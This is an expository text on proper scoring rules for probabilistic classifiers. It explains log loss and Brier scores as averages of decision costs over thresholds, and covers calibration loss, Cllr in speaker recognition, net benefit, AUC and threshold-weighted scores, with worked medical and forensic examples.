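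The result depends only on the probability of the true class, even though the other probabilities affect individual users. For example, suppose the speaker is Czech and compare the forecasts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), which both give Czech a probability of 0.2. A user at a = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) answers Czech on the first forecast and Spanish on the second, while a user at a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) answers German on the first and Czech on the second. These differences cancel over the whole simplex because the minimums that we set aside for the other classes depend only on their total probability. Brummer cites a proof by Dalkey that, with three or more classes, the log loss is the only strictly proper score that depends on the probability of the true class alone, up to scale and a constant for each outcome.

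### Brummer's proof

Brummer states the identity in section 8.2 of the 2010 thesis and proves it in an appendix. Brummer knew of no earlier integral of this kind for more than two classes.

The proof in the appendix instead replaces the components of a by the logarithms of their ratios to a_h, just as log-odds replaced thresholds. This stretches the triangle into an infinite plane, which has no edges to complicate the integration. The users who answer correctly then fill a region with a single square corner, and Brummer integrates the costs over the rest of the plane one strip at a time.

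In the example, the strip of users for whom Spanish has a larger ratio than Czech contributes ln 3.5 = 1.253. The strip of users for whom Czech has a larger ratio than Spanish but a smaller one than German contributes ln 5 − ln 3.5 = 0.357. The first number is the log loss of 0.2/0.7, the probability the forecast would give Czech if we ruled out German. The second is the log loss of 0.7, the probability the forecast gives to the caller not speaking German.

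Ferrer and Ramos restate the result in a form that allows any nonnegative weight function over the simplex. In their cost formula, N is the number of classes, although elsewhere in their paper it is the number of cases. They refer to section 7.4 of the thesis for the proofs, but that section covers only two classes.

### The Brier score with more than two classes

Ferrer and Ramos obtain the two-class Brier score from the same construction by weighting each threshold c with the Beta(2,2) density, 6c(1 − c). On the earlier cost scale this is a constant weight of 6 instead of 2, so the result is three times the Brier score. Brummer includes this factor of three, but Ferrer and Ramos leave it out.

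With three classes, the usual Brier score adds up the squared errors of all three probabilities, and no weight function over this family produces it. To show this, we need two forecasts that the family and the Brier score must rank in opposite orders. Suppose again that the caller speaks Czech, and compare these forecasts:

| Forecast (Spanish, German, Czech) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
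| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.860 | 1.204 |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.889 | 1.099 |

Both forecasts make German twice as probable as Czech. A user who acts on (0, 2/3, 1/3) and answers wrongly must have answered German, and for that user German also has a larger ratio than Czech under (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). So everyone who errs on (0, 2/3, 1/3) also errs on (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Some users, such as the one at a = (0.05, 0.65, 0.3), err only on (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), because they answer Spanish. The decision cost of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is therefore at least as high as that of the other forecast at every point of the simplex, and no nonnegative weights can give it the lower total, even though its Brier score is lower.

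In 2010 Brummer left open whether weighted averages over this family could produce every proper score for more than two classes. The example shows that they cannot, because the three-class Brier score is proper but is not such an average. With two classes, weighted averages over thresholds produce practically every proper score.

The three-class Brier score is the sum of three two-class Brier scores, one for each language. We can therefore read it as the costs of users who ask separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the caller speaks Czech, with a weight of 2 on every threshold for every question.

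### Why positive weight makes the score strict

Let p be the true probabilities and q a different forecast. Each user's cost is a proper score, and so is the average over all users. To prove that the average is strictly proper, we have to show that q has a higher expected cost than p for enough users to affect the average.

If p and q differ, a user at the midpoint between them has a positive excess cost. Let a_i be the average of p_i and q_i for each class. Both vectors sum to 1, so q_i is larger than p_i for at least one class and smaller for another. The ratio q_i/a_i is above 1 when q_i is larger than p_i and below 1 when it is smaller. A user who acts on q names the class with the largest q_i/a_i, which is therefore a class whose probability q overstates. Under the true probabilities, that class has a ratio p_i/a_i below 1, while some other class has a ratio above 1 and would have been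 a better answer.

All the inequalities in this argument are strict, so they still hold if we move a slightly in any direction. (If both vectors give some class a probability of zero, the midpoint lies on the boundary of the simplex, and we move it slightly inwards.) Every user in some region near the midpoint therefore has a higher cost under q than under p. If the weight function is positive there, the region adds a positive amount to q's expected score relative to p's. No other region can offset this, because no user has a lower cost under q than under p.

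For example, let the true probabilities be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the forecast (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). East answers Spanish in both cases and loses nothing. The user at the midpoint of the two vectors, (0.55, 0.2, 0.25), has ratios of 1.09, 0.5 and 1.2 under the forecast and answers Czech. Under the true probabilities the ratios are 0.91, 1.5 and 0.8, so German is the best answer. The excess cost is the difference between the true ratios for German and Czech, divided by K − 1, which is (1.5 − 0.8)/2 = 0.35.

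The same volume calculation as before shows that the forecast and the true probabilities lead to different answers for 22% of all users. The average excess cost over the whole simplex is the KL divergence, here 0.157. The argument therefore also proves Gibbs' inequality, which states that the KL divergence is positive unless the two vectors are equal. Ferrer and Ramos start from this inequality to show that the log loss is proper.

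The two-class picture of tents adding up to a dome carries over to three classes. One user's minimum expected cost, plotted above the triangle, is a surface with three flat pieces, one above each decision region, that meet in creases. Forecasts under the same flat piece are interchangeable for that user. Averaging over all users spreads the creases over the whole triangle and gives a smooth dome of height −Σ p_i ln p_i. Gneiting and Raftery prove, for any number of classes, that a regular score is strictly proper exactly when the corresponding surface contains no straight line segment. They treat scores as rewards instead of losses, so their surface curves the other way.

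### What happens when some users have no weight

With two classes, the score is not strict if there is any gap in the weights. Suppose an evaluator counts every threshold except those between 10% and 20%. If the true probability is 15%, forecasts of 12%, 15% and 18% all have the lowest possible expected score, because no weighted threshold lies between them.

Evaluators do use scores with gaps. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a competition for detecting whether a given person is speaking in a recording. According to *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, the official criterion put all its weight on two thresholds, at log-likelihood ratios of 4.59 and 6.91 (likelihood ratios of about 100 and 1,000). A system therefore got the same score for reporting a ratio of 200 as for reporting 900, whether or not the person was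 speaking.

A gap matters less with three classes. Suppose we remove every user in the middle of the triangle, where all three components of a are above 0.2. The forecasts (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) both lie in the middle of the gap, but a user at a = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) still answers Spanish on one and German on the other, because the segment separating these two answers runs from a through the middle of the triangle to the opposite side.

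The same construction works for any two forecasts. If they differ, they give different ratios between the probabilities of some two classes. We can choose a so that the ratio of its components for those two classes lies between the two values, and put nearly all of a's total on the remaining class so that neither forecast leads to choosing that class. Positive weight near the three corners of the triangle is therefore enough to make the score strict, and the weight need not be positive everywhere.

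Removing the corners has the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator drops every user for whom some error costs more than 10, that is, every user whose a has a component below 0.05. No remaining user then has a component above 0.9. On a forecast of (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), each remaining user's ratio for Spanish is at least 0.94/0.9 = 1.04, and their ratios for German and Czech are at most 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. They all answer Spanish, and they do the same on a forecast of (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The two forecasts get the same score whatever language the caller speaks, so the score is not strict.

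### Strict scores can rank wrong forecasts differently

Strictness guarantees only that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Suppose the true probabilities are 90% Spanish, 8% German and 2% Czech. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper, so both are lowest on average for exactly this forecast. But they disagree about the following two:

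| Forecast (Spanish, German, Czech) | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) | 0.0007 | 0.043 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.0158 | 0.037 |

The forecast of (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) is closer to the truth in percentage points, and its excess Brier score is far lower. But it gives Czech only a twentieth of its true probability. That error does serious harm to users who lose a lot when they misroute a Czech speaker, and the log loss gives those users enough weight to reverse the ranking.

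## The case for cross-entropy when the costs are unknown

Developers often choose between imperfect models before anyone knows what the errors will cost. A program that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker may control access to bank accounts or search an archive. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, point out that a missed match may cost much more in the search than at the bank. They recommend that such a program output probabilities, so that each user can make the Bayes decision for their own costs. The developer should then judge the probabilities by a proper score such as cross-entropy or the Brier score.

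The score should be strict because any threshold may turn out to matter. A low excess log loss also limits the harm to each user. If the two error costs add up to 1, a wrong forecast costs a user at most the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and this gap is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. For the men with a forecast of 15% and a true probability of 25%, the limit is 0.13, and South's actual excess cost was 0.05.

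The Brier score is also strict, and it gives an even tighter limit because the gap is the square root of the excess Brier score, so preferring cross-entropy takes another argument. Ferrer and Ramos recommend cross-entropy as the default because it weights all operating points uniformly, and because the Brier score gives little weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where high-stakes systems may need good probabilities. The first reason depends on the cost scale, since the Brier score has the uniform weight when the two costs add up to 1, so their preference rests mainly on the second.

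### Hard decisions in speaker recognition

This position developed in speaker recognition. According to Martin, one of the organisers, NIST has coordinated evaluations in that field since 1996. For each trial, participants submitted a score and a hard decision about whether the target speaker was speaking. NIST's main criterion, the detection cost function, was the average cost of these decisions, calculated with error costs and a class frequency that NIST had fixed in advance.

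Brummer, who took part in seven of these evaluations between 2000 and 2010, objected that users can neither see nor change the costs and class frequency behind a hard decision. A bank checking callers' identities expects most of them to be genuine, while an investigator searching a database expects almost every comparison to involve two different people. In 2010 George Doddington, another organiser, moved the operating point by a factor of about 100. Brummer writes that the change showed participants that their recognisers could do more than they had believed.

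### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

In Brummer's alternative, the system outputs a likelihood ratio, which here is how likely the recordings are if they come from one speaker, divided by how likely they are if they come from two. The user supplies the prior, the probability they assign to a match before hearing the recordings, and multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

Suppose the ratio is 50. For a bank that expects 90% of callers to be genuine, the odds rise from 9 to 450, a probability of 99.8%. For an investigator who expects one match among 10,000 recordings, the same ratio gives a probability of only 0.5%.

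Brummer proposed a score for such outputs in 2004. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, developed it further, and Brummer wrote an introduction to the method with David van Leeuwen in 2007. The score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. To calculate it, we convert each ratio LR into a probability using a prior of 50%, which gives LR/(1 + LR). We then take the log loss to base 2, average it within each class and average the two results:

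Cllr = ½ × (mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs) + ½ × (mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs)

A likelihood ratio of 50 has a loss of 0.03 if the speakers are the same and 5.67 if they are different. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1.

The score covers many kinds of user because each user compares the likelihood ratio with a single cutoff. A user with threshold c acts when the ratio exceeds c/(1 − c) divided by the prior odds. This cutoff is 9 for someone with a prior of 50% who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, and also for someone with a prior of 10% who considers the two errors equally bad. Varying the costs at a prior of 50% therefore covers every cutoff that any other prior could require, and Brummer interprets the score as an average over either costs or priors.

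NIST listed Cllr as an alternative criterion in its speaker evaluations of 2006, 2008 and 2010. In 2012 NIST required every system to output the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and stopped collecting decisions, because a user can work out the detection threshold when the output is this ratio. The official criterion still scored only two thresholds that year, so NIST adopted the output Brummer wanted but not the average over all thresholds.

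### Normalised cross-entropy and calibration loss

A cross-entropy value is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the class frequencies. Ferrer and Ramos normalise it by dividing it by the cross-entropy of a naive system that always states the class frequencies. A normalised value above 1 means that users would do better, averaged over all thresholds, with the class frequencies alone. For the 100 men with a forecast of 15%, the cross-entropy was 0.596. Always stating the observed frequency of 25% would have given 0.562, so the normalised value is 1.06. Cllr needs no further normalisation because the naive system scores 1.

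Forecasts with a value above 1 may still contain useful information. The developer can check by recalibrating them with a function that replaces each stated probability with a better one. Ferrer and Ramos define the calibration loss as the resulting fall in cross-entropy. The remaining cross-entropy measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate the classes. For the 100 men, recalibration changes 15% to 25%, which lowers the cross-entropy by 0.034 and leaves 0.562. The naive system also scores 0.562, so these forecasts have no discrimination.

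The idea has a precedent in NIST's evaluations, which compared each system's actual detection cost with the cost it would have had at the best possible threshold on its scores. The gap measured how badly the participants had set their thresholds. Brummer extended the comparison from decisions to likelihoods.

Ferrer and Ramos mostly use a recalibration with few parameters. It multiplies the logarithm of every probability by one number, adds a constant for each class, and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. The multiplier corrects overconfidence or underconfidence, and the constants correct wrong class frequencies. They fit it by cross-validation, so they never measure the improvement on the cases used for fitting. Otherwise, the recalibration could fit chance variation, which would overstate the calibration loss.

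### One recalibration for every proper score

With two classes, among recalibrations that preserve the order of the forecasts, one minimises every proper score at once on the data used to fit it. The calibration loss therefore does not depend on which proper score the developer minimises when fitting such a recalibration. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) procedure, which dates from 1955, finds it.

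Suppose six men have forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fifth and sixth have cancer. We write the outcomes in order of the forecasts: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, we pool the men with those two values and give them all the average of their outcomes, and we repeat this until the values never fall. The second, third and fourth men are pooled, with an average of 1/3, so the recalibrated forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

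Brummer proves in an appendix that PAV is optimal for all regular proper scores with two classes. The integral over thresholds gives a short explanation. A recalibration that preserves the order of the men can change only a clinic's cut-off, the point in the list above which the clinic orders biopsies. Ordering a biopsy adds c to the cost if the man has no cancer and subtracts 1 − c if he does. Raising c therefore makes every biopsy less worthwhile by the same amount, so the best cut-off can only move towards the higher forecasts. Each man is above the best cut-off until c reaches a certain value and below it afterwards, and PAV gives him that value as his forecast.

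In the example, clinics with thresholds below 1/3 do best with five biopsies, at a total cost of 2c for two false alarms. Clinics with higher thresholds do best with two biopsies, at a cost of 1 − c for the missed cancer. The two costs are equal at c = 1/3, the value PAV assigned. With the PAV values, every clinic has the lowest cost that any cut-off could give it, so every weighted sum of their costs is also as low as possible.

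A developer who doesn't know the costs can therefore calculate the best recalibration without choosing between cross-entropy and any other proper score. However, PAV fits the data so closely that Ferrer and Ramos do not expect other data to reproduce the minimum. In the example, it gives three men probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the log loss would be infinite if a similar case turned out differently. PAV also needs to rank forecasts from low to high, so Ferrer and Ramos use their other recalibration when there are more than two classes.

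### Ranking models by calibration error

Much recent machine-learning research instead reports the expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by sorting cases into bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each bin's mean probability and observed frequency. With more than two classes, they use only the probability of the most likely class. Ferrer and Ramos use simulated and real data to argue against ranking models by this error.

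One simulation generated 100,000 cases from two classes with frequencies of 60% and 40%, so the true probabilities were known. One system output these probabilities. Two others distorted them by multiplying the logarithms of the probabilities by 0.48, which made the forecasts underconfident, or by 2, which made them overconfident. A fourth system output the true probabilities for a harder set of cases. The first three systems had the same error rate, because the distortions don't change which class is more probable. The last three had the same normalised cross-entropy, although the two distorted systems were miscalibrated and the fourth was perfectly calibrated. The overconfident system even had a better Brier score than the fourth.

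In a smaller simulation with 400 cases, the expected calibration error was slightly above zero even for the true probabilities, because the bins had picked up chance variation. Calibration loss can also mislead if the recalibration is too simple. In a simulation with ten classes, one system assumed the wrong class frequencies, and calibration loss measured with temperature scaling, which fits a multiplier but no constants, understated the error.

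The real data came from nine tasks in speech, image and text processing. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and model | Normalised cross-entropy | After recalibration | Calibration loss (share of cross-entropy) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker or not, Australian recordings | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| Sentiment of a text, GPT-2 with four examples | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 34.8% |
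| Images in 10 classes, ResNet-20 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Images in 10 classes, RepVGG | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| Images in 100 classes, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The speaker system separated the voices almost perfectly, but its probabilities were worse than always predicting the class frequencies. Nearly all of its cross-entropy came from miscalibration. Miscalibration made up a smaller share of the sentiment model's cross-entropy, yet that model's expected calibration error was about four times as high. The 100-class RepVGG model had a higher expected calibration error than the ten-class version, but recalibration would barely reduce its cross-entropy.

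Choosing between models by calibration error can lead to the worse one. After recalibration, ResNet-20 had an expected calibration error of 0.8% on the ten-class images, compared with 3.2% for RepVGG without recalibration. RepVGG still had the lower normalised cross-entropy, at 0.092 against 0.101, and lower costs at all three of the cost settings that Ferrer and Ramos tried. Researchers often report accuracy alongside calibration error, but Ferrer and Ramos argue that the two measures can disagree, with no rule for choosing between them.

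These results also show a weakness of cross-entropy. After recalibration, ResNet-20 and another model, VGG19, had nearly equal normalised cross-entropies of 0.101 and 0.103. VGG19 made fewer errors, with a normalised error rate of 0.069 against 0.083, but ResNet-20 had slightly lower costs when the models could decline to answer for a small fixed penalty. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that a developer who knows the costs should use them instead of cross-entropy. A developer who knows only something about the costs can weight a score towards chosen thresholds, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* does.

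### The objection about class frequencies

Cross-entropy averages over costs, but only at the class frequencies of the test data. Users may face different frequencies, which vary from place to place just as costs do.

Ferrer and Ramos deal with part of this problem by reweighting. They average the log loss within each class, then combine the averages using the class frequencies expected in deployment. This avoids discarding or duplicating test cases, and Ferrer also uses the deployment frequencies to compute expected costs. But reweighting doesn't change the forecasts. The model still gives 15% to the man whose probability among South's older patients is 28%, and reweighted cross-entropy penalises it for that. The penalty is right if users will take the forecast as it is, but too harsh if they will correct it first.

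If a system outputs likelihood ratios, the new prior can enter both the forecasts and the average. Let λ be the likelihood ratio above which a user acts, M the share of matches the user misses and F the share of non-matches that raise a false alarm. At a prior of π, the user's average cost is π(1 − c)(M + λF). M and F depend only on λ, so for a given λ the prior changes only the weight π(1 − c). After normalisation, cross-entropy at a prior of 1% gives a λ of 99 about twelve times as much weight as Cllr does, and a λ of 1 about half as much.

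Cross-entropy at one class frequency therefore covers all the decisions that users at other frequencies would face, although it may give them the wrong weights. Developers can correct the weights by reweighting if they know the frequency in deployment. If nobody knows it, they can calculate the cross-entropy at every class frequency.

### Cross-entropy plotted against the prior

Forensic scientists have adopted this approach because an expert can report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. According to Brummer, Daniel Ramos promoted the logarithmic score in forensic speaker recognition, and other researchers proposed it for comparing glass fragments. Forensic researchers now commonly plot the cross-entropy of a set of test cases against the prior. The value of the curve at a prior of 50% is Cllr.

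*A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) applies such plots to DNA from the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers. Analysts can use it to identify a man's DNA in a sample that is mostly a woman's, for example after a sexual assault. Sometimes the suspect's profile matches the sample but is not in the reference database. The simplest likelihood ratio, 1 divided by the profile's frequency in the database, is then undefined because the frequency is zero.

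They compared nine methods for this situation on nine simulated populations. Some methods use little more than the size of the database. Others use the number of profiles that occur once, twice and so on, and a third group models the genetic markers that make up each profile. The ranking was stable across a wide range of priors, so a single prior was enough to compare the methods here.

The methods differed mainly in calibration loss. Those based on how often profiles recur did best, and those that model genetic markers did worst. Cereda and colleagues suggest that the marker models assign probability to many profiles that no man in the population has, which makes real profiles seem too rare and the likelihood ratios too large. Yet among the cases with a match, the marker models separated true matches from coincidences better than the recurrence methods did, so better calibration could make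 them the most useful.

Cereda and colleagues estimate calibration loss with PAV, and they say that PAV overstates the cross-entropy that remains after recalibration. Ferrer and Ramos warn that PAV may understate this cross-entropy. Their warning is more convincing when the same cases serve for fitting and testing, because PAV then gives a cross-entropy at least as low as any other recalibration that preserves the order of the forecasts. This includes the ideal recalibration if it preserves that order.

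The choice of population affected Cllr much more than the ranking. In the largest population with equal chances of fatherhood, two randomly chosen men shared a profile about once in 18,000 comparisons, but in the smallest it was about once in 190. Every method gave coincidental matches large likelihood ratios, and these matches accounted for much of the cross-entropy, so Cllr was worse in small populations. Reweighting by priors cannot correct for this, because the share of innocent men who match changes with the population.

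## The case for weighting only the thresholds that matter

An average over all thresholds includes many that nobody will use. A clinic with a threshold of 1% would accept 99 unnecessary biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, and a clinic with a threshold of 60% would not biopsy a man with a 55% risk. If every real clinic has a threshold between 5% and 20%, then for the 100 men with a forecast of 15%, of whom 25 had cancer, these thresholds contribute 0.155 of the cross-entropy of 0.596, and thresholds that no clinic uses contribute the rest.

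Those clinics can determine which model looks better. Suppose that 20 of 100 men have high-grade cancer and that two models, A and B, are both calibrated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50 men at 4%, 50 at 36% | 80 men at 10%, 20 at 60% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.411 | 0.395 |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| Cost per man at North (c = 0.1) | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Cost per man at South (c = 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.080 |

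B has a better cross-entropy and Brier score than A, but A has lower decision costs at every threshold between 4% and 20%. B has lower costs between 20% and 60%, and the costs are equal elsewhere. No real clinic would have lower costs with B, and North's would be 60% higher. The remedy is to use what we know about the decisions to choose the weights, and statisticians, doctors and speaker-recognition researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

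### Net benefit

The simplest way is to score the model at one threshold at a time. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit, which medical researchers now use widely:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × c/(1 − c)

Here n is the number of patients. The factor c/(1 − c) converts false positives into the equivalent number of missed cases. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so 19 false positives cancel one true positive. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the frequency of the disease minus B(c)/(1 − c), where B(c) is the Bayes expected cost, so net benefit and Bayes expected cost rank models identically at any one threshold. North's net benefit is 0.144 with model A and 0.111 with model B, which is no better than giving everyone a biopsy.

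A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, and doctors compare models over the range of thresholds they consider reasonable. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses net benefit to argue against the Brier score in medicine. In its main example, surgeons decide whether to remove a cancer patient's lymph nodes. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does little harm, so a low threshold is appropriate. One test finds 95% of the affected patients and raises a false alarm for 50% of the others, while for a second test these rates are 50% and 5%.

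| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Operate on no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier scores treat each test result as a forecast of 0 or 1. They rank the specific test first and rank operating on no one above the sensitive test, although operating on no one is the worst choice at a threshold of 5%.

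The argument applies to cross-entropy too. With forecasts of 0 and 1, both tests have infinite cross-entropy because both make mistakes. If we instead forecast the frequency of spread among patients with the same test result, the cross-entropy is 0.393 for the specific test and 0.418 for the sensitive one, so it also favours the wrong test. The sensitive test is better at thresholds below 20%, but the specific test's advantage at higher thresholds outweighs this in the average.

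Assel and colleagues found the same problem with miscalibrated models. They took a well-calibrated model and shifted its forecasts up or down without changing how it ranked patients. A version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). The calibrated version was best on both measures, so the problem arises when a developer must choose between imperfect models, which is the usual situation.

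Their conclusion applies only to clinical use. They accept the Brier score as an overall measure of forecast quality and have used it in the early stages of model development. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) makes a similar case against the F score, which combines precision (the share of positive results that are correct) with sensitivity.

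### The area under the ROC curve and the H-measure

Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of cancers found against the share of healthy men who get a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen man without, counting ties as one half. Reporting it seems to require no assumptions about costs.

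Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that AUC can be read as an average cost whose weights depend on the model. If we draw thresholds from a calibrated model's own forecasts and average the Bayes expected cost over them, we get 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), where π is the frequency of the disease.

Models A and B both have an AUC of 0.75. For A, AUC puts half the weight on a threshold of 4%, where the cost is 0.032, and half on 36%, where it is 0.128. For B, it puts 80% of the weight on a threshold of 10% and 20% on 60%, and the cost is 0.080 at both. Each average is 0.080, which is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.75). The models tie only because AUC averages their costs over different thresholds. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The seriousness of a missed cancer depends on the disease and the patient,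 so it should not change with the model.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's reading assumes that users always choose the best cut-off for their costs. Their interpretation instead uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the cut-off and spreads the costs evenly, whatever the cut-off. The expected cost then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on the costs are the same for every model. This interpretation is consistent, but it describes users who ignore their costs when they choose a cut-off. Under it, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a random ranking.

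AUC has a better justification when capacity is limited. If a clinic must do exactly K biopsies, its total cost is cK + (1 − c)P − T, where P is the number of men with cancer and T is the number it finds. Only T depends on the model, so the best model ranks the most cancers among the first K men, whatever c is. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for such cases when K is uncertain.

Hand proposed the H-measure for users who decide each case separately. The evaluator chooses one distribution over c for all models and averages each model's cost over it. The H-measure is 1 minus the ratio of this average to an uninformative classifier's average cost. The default distribution is Beta(2,2), which peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. Hand considered a uniform distribution unrealistic because it makes extreme costs as likely as moderate ones.

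The default suits our clinics badly. It gives an H of 0.13 for model A and 0.26 for model B, because most of its weight lies above 20%. Hand asked researchers to report a second value based on their own beliefs about the costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) repeats this advice and replaces the default with an asymmetric distribution when one class is rarer than the other.

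The H-measure also differs from a proper score in using the best cut-off for each model at each cost, instead of the cut-off that users would choose if they took the forecasts at face value. A badly miscalibrated model can therefore have an excellent H. As with AUC, users benefit from a high score only after someone recalibrates the model.

### Weights that peak at one threshold

A tailored proper score keeps the forecasts at face value and changes only the weight function. Buja and colleagues use weights of the form

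w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

Setting α = β = 0 gives log loss, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant factor. As α and β grow, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β). For a target threshold of 30%, α = 6 and β = 14 give a weight distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1.

Buja and colleagues were mainly interested in training. If a model can represent the true probabilities, training with any strictly proper score will recover them given enough data. A simpler model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. They demonstrate this with 4,000 simulated points on a square, in an example borrowed from Hand and Vinciotti. The probability of the event rises with the angle around one corner, like a spiral staircase, so points with equal probability lie on a straight line through that corner, at a different angle for each probability. Logistic regression,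 the standard linear model for probabilities, can only produce parallel lines. When they trained it with log loss, its line for 30% ran nearly parallel to the true line for 50%. With the tailored weights, it ran close to the true line for 30%.

The effect was smaller on a real dataset of 724 records used to predict diabetes. Buja and colleagues centred the weights on a threshold of 90% and tested each method on 200 random test sets. Tailoring clearly reduced decision costs at a threshold of 95%, made a borderline difference at 90% and was slightly worse at 50%. Tailoring also makes training harder. With logistic regression, log loss is convex, so an algorithm that moves downhill reaches the best fit, but the tailored losses and even the Brier score are not convex.

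*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* reports a much larger test, in speaker recognition. Brümmer and Doddington calibrated one recogniser's scores by multiplying them by one number and adding another. They chose the two numbers on about 120 million training scores and tested the result on about 80 million trials from NIST's 2012 evaluation, whose criterion used only two thresholds, both high.

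The usual method minimises the log loss at a chosen prior. Lowering the prior moves weight towards higher thresholds, but under log loss the peak of the weighting moves only half as far as the prior's log-odds, and the weights spread out. Under the Brier score the peak moves nearly the full distance. The Brier score and an asymmetric rule between it and log loss gave lower costs on NIST's criterion than log loss. The boosting loss, which puts even more weight on extremes than log loss, performed very poorly.

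A comparison with the ideal recalibration explains the result. Two numbers were not enough to calibrate the scores at every threshold. Log loss calibrated them better at low thresholds, while the Brier score did better at the high thresholds that NIST counted. Brümmer and Doddington warn that the Brier score's advantage may disappear with less training data, other recognisers or other thresholds. They add that log loss's wide spread over thresholds protects complex models against overtraining, or fitting chance features of the training data.

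### Averaging over an interval

Choosing beta weights requires an expert to say how spread out the costs are, which few can do. Suppose a doctor says that thresholds are around 12%, and a statistician chooses Beta(2,8), which peaks at 12.5%. This puts 44% of the weight above 20% and only 49% between 5% and 20%. Model B's average cost is still 0.002 per man lower than model A's, although A is better throughout the range the doctor had in mind.

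Flores and colleagues ask the expert only for a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and then weight the thresholds between them evenly. The calculation needs no integration. We clip every forecast to the interval, so that values below a become a and values above b become b, and do the same to the outcomes coded 0 and 1. If thresholds are spread evenly in log-odds, then

average cost = (log loss of clipped forecasts − log loss of clipped outcomes) / (ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)))

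This works because log loss adds up costs over thresholds. Clipping leaves the costs inside the interval unchanged and makes the costs outside it the same for every forecast. The clipped outcomes have only these outside costs, so subtracting their log loss removes those costs from the total.

For an interval from 5% to 20%, model A's forecasts of 4% and 36% become 5% and 20%, and model B's 60% becomes 20%.

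| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of clipped forecasts | 0.446 | 0.471 |
| Log loss of clipped outcomes | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Difference | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Average cost (difference divided by 1.558) | 0.053 | 0.069 |

The ranking now agrees with the clinics' costs. If thresholds are instead spread evenly in percentage points, we use the Brier score in the same way and divide the difference by 2(b − a). The average costs are then 0.058 for A and 0.073 for B. The paper's version again omits the factor of 2, and its log loss formula has the signs reversed.

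Flores and colleagues present their method as an answer to Assel's objection. In the lymph-node example, the average costs over thresholds from 5% to 20% are 0.059 for the sensitive test, 0.093 for the specific test, 0.100 for operating on everyone and 0.175 for operating on no one. The sensitive test comes first, as it should. The order is the same as at 5%, except that operating on everyone falls behind the specific test because the cost of operating on everyone rises quickly with the threshold. Their simulation of the miscalibrated models is less reliable. It gives the "well calibrated" model a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates risk, 0.17 against 0.15, which should not happen with a million simulated cases if the first model is calibrated.

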